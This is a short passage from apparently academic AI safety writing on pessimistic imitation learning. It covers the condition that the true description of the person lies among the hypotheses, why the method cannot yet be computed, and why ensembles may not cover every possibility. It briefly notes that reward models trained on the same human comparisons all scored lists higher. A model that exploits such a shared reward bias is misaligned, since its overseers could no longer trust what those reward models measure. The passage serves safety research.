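If the hypotheses include the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the person. Requests for help also become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

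The condition about the true description is demanding. Taylor et al. (2016) note the same requirement in a method for classifiers that abstain whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, and say that efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator either, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons did not cover every possibility, since they all gave higher scores to lists.
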